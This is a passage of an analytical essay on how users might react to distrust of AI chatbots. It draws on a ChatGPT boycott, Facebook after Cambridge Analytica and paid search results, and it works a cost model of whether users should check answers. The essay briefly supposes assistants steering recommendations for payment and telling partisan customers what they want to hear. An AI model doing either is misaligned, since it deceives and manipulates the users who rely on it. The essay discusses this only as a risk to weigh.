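Claude gained most from the boycott. Apptopia estimates that its share of daily users rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, while ChatGPT's fell to 38.7%, from almost 52% six months earlier. The combined audience of the seven apps still grew by 5% in March, so people who left ChatGPT seem to have moved to other assistants, and new users outnumbered any who gave up on AI altogether.

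The boycott does not explain all of this. March was the fourth month in a row that ChatGPT's share fell, and a new Claude feature made switching easier by importing a user's memories from another assistant. Apptopia's user counts also call for caution. It reports 114,000 daily users for DeepSeek, or about 1% of the total, which implies only about 11 million daily users for all seven apps. Pew's survey implies that more than 60 million American adults use chatbots every day. An Ipsos (2026) survey of 2,021 adults from 3 to 6 March found that 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% had used Claude.

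The boycott offers some evidence about whom people would blame in a backlash against AI. Boycotters punished OpenAI for a decision that they objected to and a rival had refused to make. But they were protesting against what OpenAI might help the military do, and nobody had accused ChatGPT of misleading them.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, which broke in March 2018, gives a longer view of distrust and use. The Ponemon Institute, which studies privacy, found that the share of Facebook users who thought the company was committed to protecting their personal information fell from 79% in 2017 to 27% within weeks of the news.

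A Pew survey that spring also found that 26% of adult Facebook users in the United States had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, and 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more. But the share of American adults who used Facebook held steady in Pew's surveys, at 68% in January 2018 and 69% in early 2019. Facebook's count of daily users in the United States and Canada was 185 million in the first quarter of 2018 and 186 million in the last. In Europe the count fell from 282 million to 278 million and then recovered. Facebook blamed the dip on the EU's new privacy law, which took effect that May.

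People can delete an app in anger without leaving the service for long, so ChatGPT's uninstalls may not mean a lasting loss of users. Facebook is still the biggest social network for news, according to Press Gazette.

An AI company would find it harder than a social network to keep customers who distrusted its product. People who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, but they can switch from ChatGPT to Claude without their friends having to switch too. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use go together much more closely for chatbots than for social media. It suggests that people choose to ask a chatbot about the news, whereas on social media they often come across news while doing something else. Some customers could still stay with an assistant they distrust because they depend on it.

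### Search engines after paid results

Search engines are a closer comparison, because people consult them on purpose and can switch in seconds. By the early 2000s several mixed paid results with ordinary ones, and in 2002 the Federal Trade Commission urged the industry to label the paid results clearly. A 2004 Pew survey found that only 38% of American search users knew there was a difference between paid and unpaid results, and about one in six said they could always tell which was which. Nearly half said they would stop using search engines if they thought it wasn't made clear which results were paid.

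The share of American internet users who used a search engine on a typical day rose from 30% in 2004 to 59% in early 2012. The share of search users who called search engines fair and unbiased hardly changed, from 68% in 2004 to 66% in 2012. The Federal Trade Commission wrote to search companies again in 2013 because the labels on ads had become harder to notice.

People's threats to leave predicted their behaviour poorly, and the 63% who said they would trust AI search less with ads may be no more reliable. But most people hadn't noticed the practice, so they can hardly have been reacting to it. Search is therefore better evidence that poorly labelled advertising can persist for years than that people would tolerate it if they knew about it. Someone who distrusts the first search result can also click on the fourth, while an assistant may give one recommendation and a reason for it, so selling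 that recommendation would be a more serious betrayal than selling a link.

### Whether a backlash would protect people

People who welcome a backlash can argue that wary users are safer, and there is some evidence that suspicion makes people check. In the Reuters Institute's survey, people who got news from chatbots were more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked on a source to verify the news. About 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot, a little under half of the 9% who used one for news. These habits are self-reported, so the true figure may be lower.

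Whether users should become warier or give up depends on how common steering is and how well they can catch it. Suppose a good answer is worth $10 more to the student than the next best source, and a steered one costs them $100. If a share *q* of answers is steered, relying on all of them gains, on average,

10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q dollars per answer

This is positive as long as fewer than one answer in 11, or about 9%, is steered. Suppose checking an answer takes $2 worth of time and always exposes steering. Checking then beats blind reliance once more than 2% of answers are steered, and it beats giving up until 80% are. If checks catch only half of the steered answers, checking is the best policy only between 4% and about 13%. The figures are invented, but they show how the two sides can reasonably disagree. People should want wary users if they think steering is rare and easy to catch,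 but fewer users if they think it is common and invisible.

A backlash might also improve companies' behaviour. Altman later called the Pentagon deal "opportunistic and sloppy", Futurism reports, although ChatGPT had lost only a small part of its audience to the boycott. xAI apologised for Grok's posts and changed its prompt while downloads were rising sharply. Companies evidently care about bad publicity even when few customers leave. They may not care for long, though. Forrester expects Anthropic to eventually drop its promise to keep Claude free of ads.

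### What people would lose

How much harm a backlash would do depends on what people would use instead. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 28% of American adults say that chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% say the opposite. A fifth use them for medical advice. People who feel well informed may not be, but in NPR's test of foreign propaganda, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines.

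People who gave up chatbots would also be returning to news sources that few Americans have much confidence in. In Gallup (2026), 17% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in newspapers and 14% in television news, compared with 20% in large technology companies. Low confidence doesn't make newspapers less accurate, and someone who would read good reporting instead might lose little by giving up a chatbot. But a person who turned away from chatbots because they distrusted powerful institutions might well distrust newspapers too, and rely on a favourite influencer instead.

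Many people who stopped using chatbots would still get answers from AI. Six in ten American adults already read the AI summaries above search results, and those summaries did worse than the chatbots in NPR's test. A student who stopped asking ChatGPT about laptops and went back to Google would probably still read an AI's answer first.

The other fear is that people will split among assistants that share their politics. Attitudes to the industry have begun to divide by party. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to lack confidence in AI companies, but by 2026 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked it. The Reuters Institute found that people on the far left and far right are the most likely to get news from chatbots, though this is partly because they follow the news more closely.

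None of this shows that people choose an assistant for its politics. Grok's new model and companions explain its growth at least as well as its politics do, and ChatGPT still has several times as many American users. The boycott is the better warning, because within days it moved people between assistants over a political dispute. If a future scandal sent liberals to one assistant and conservatives to another, each company would have a commercial reason to tell its customers what they wanted to hear, and users would be less likely to notice a slant they agreed with.
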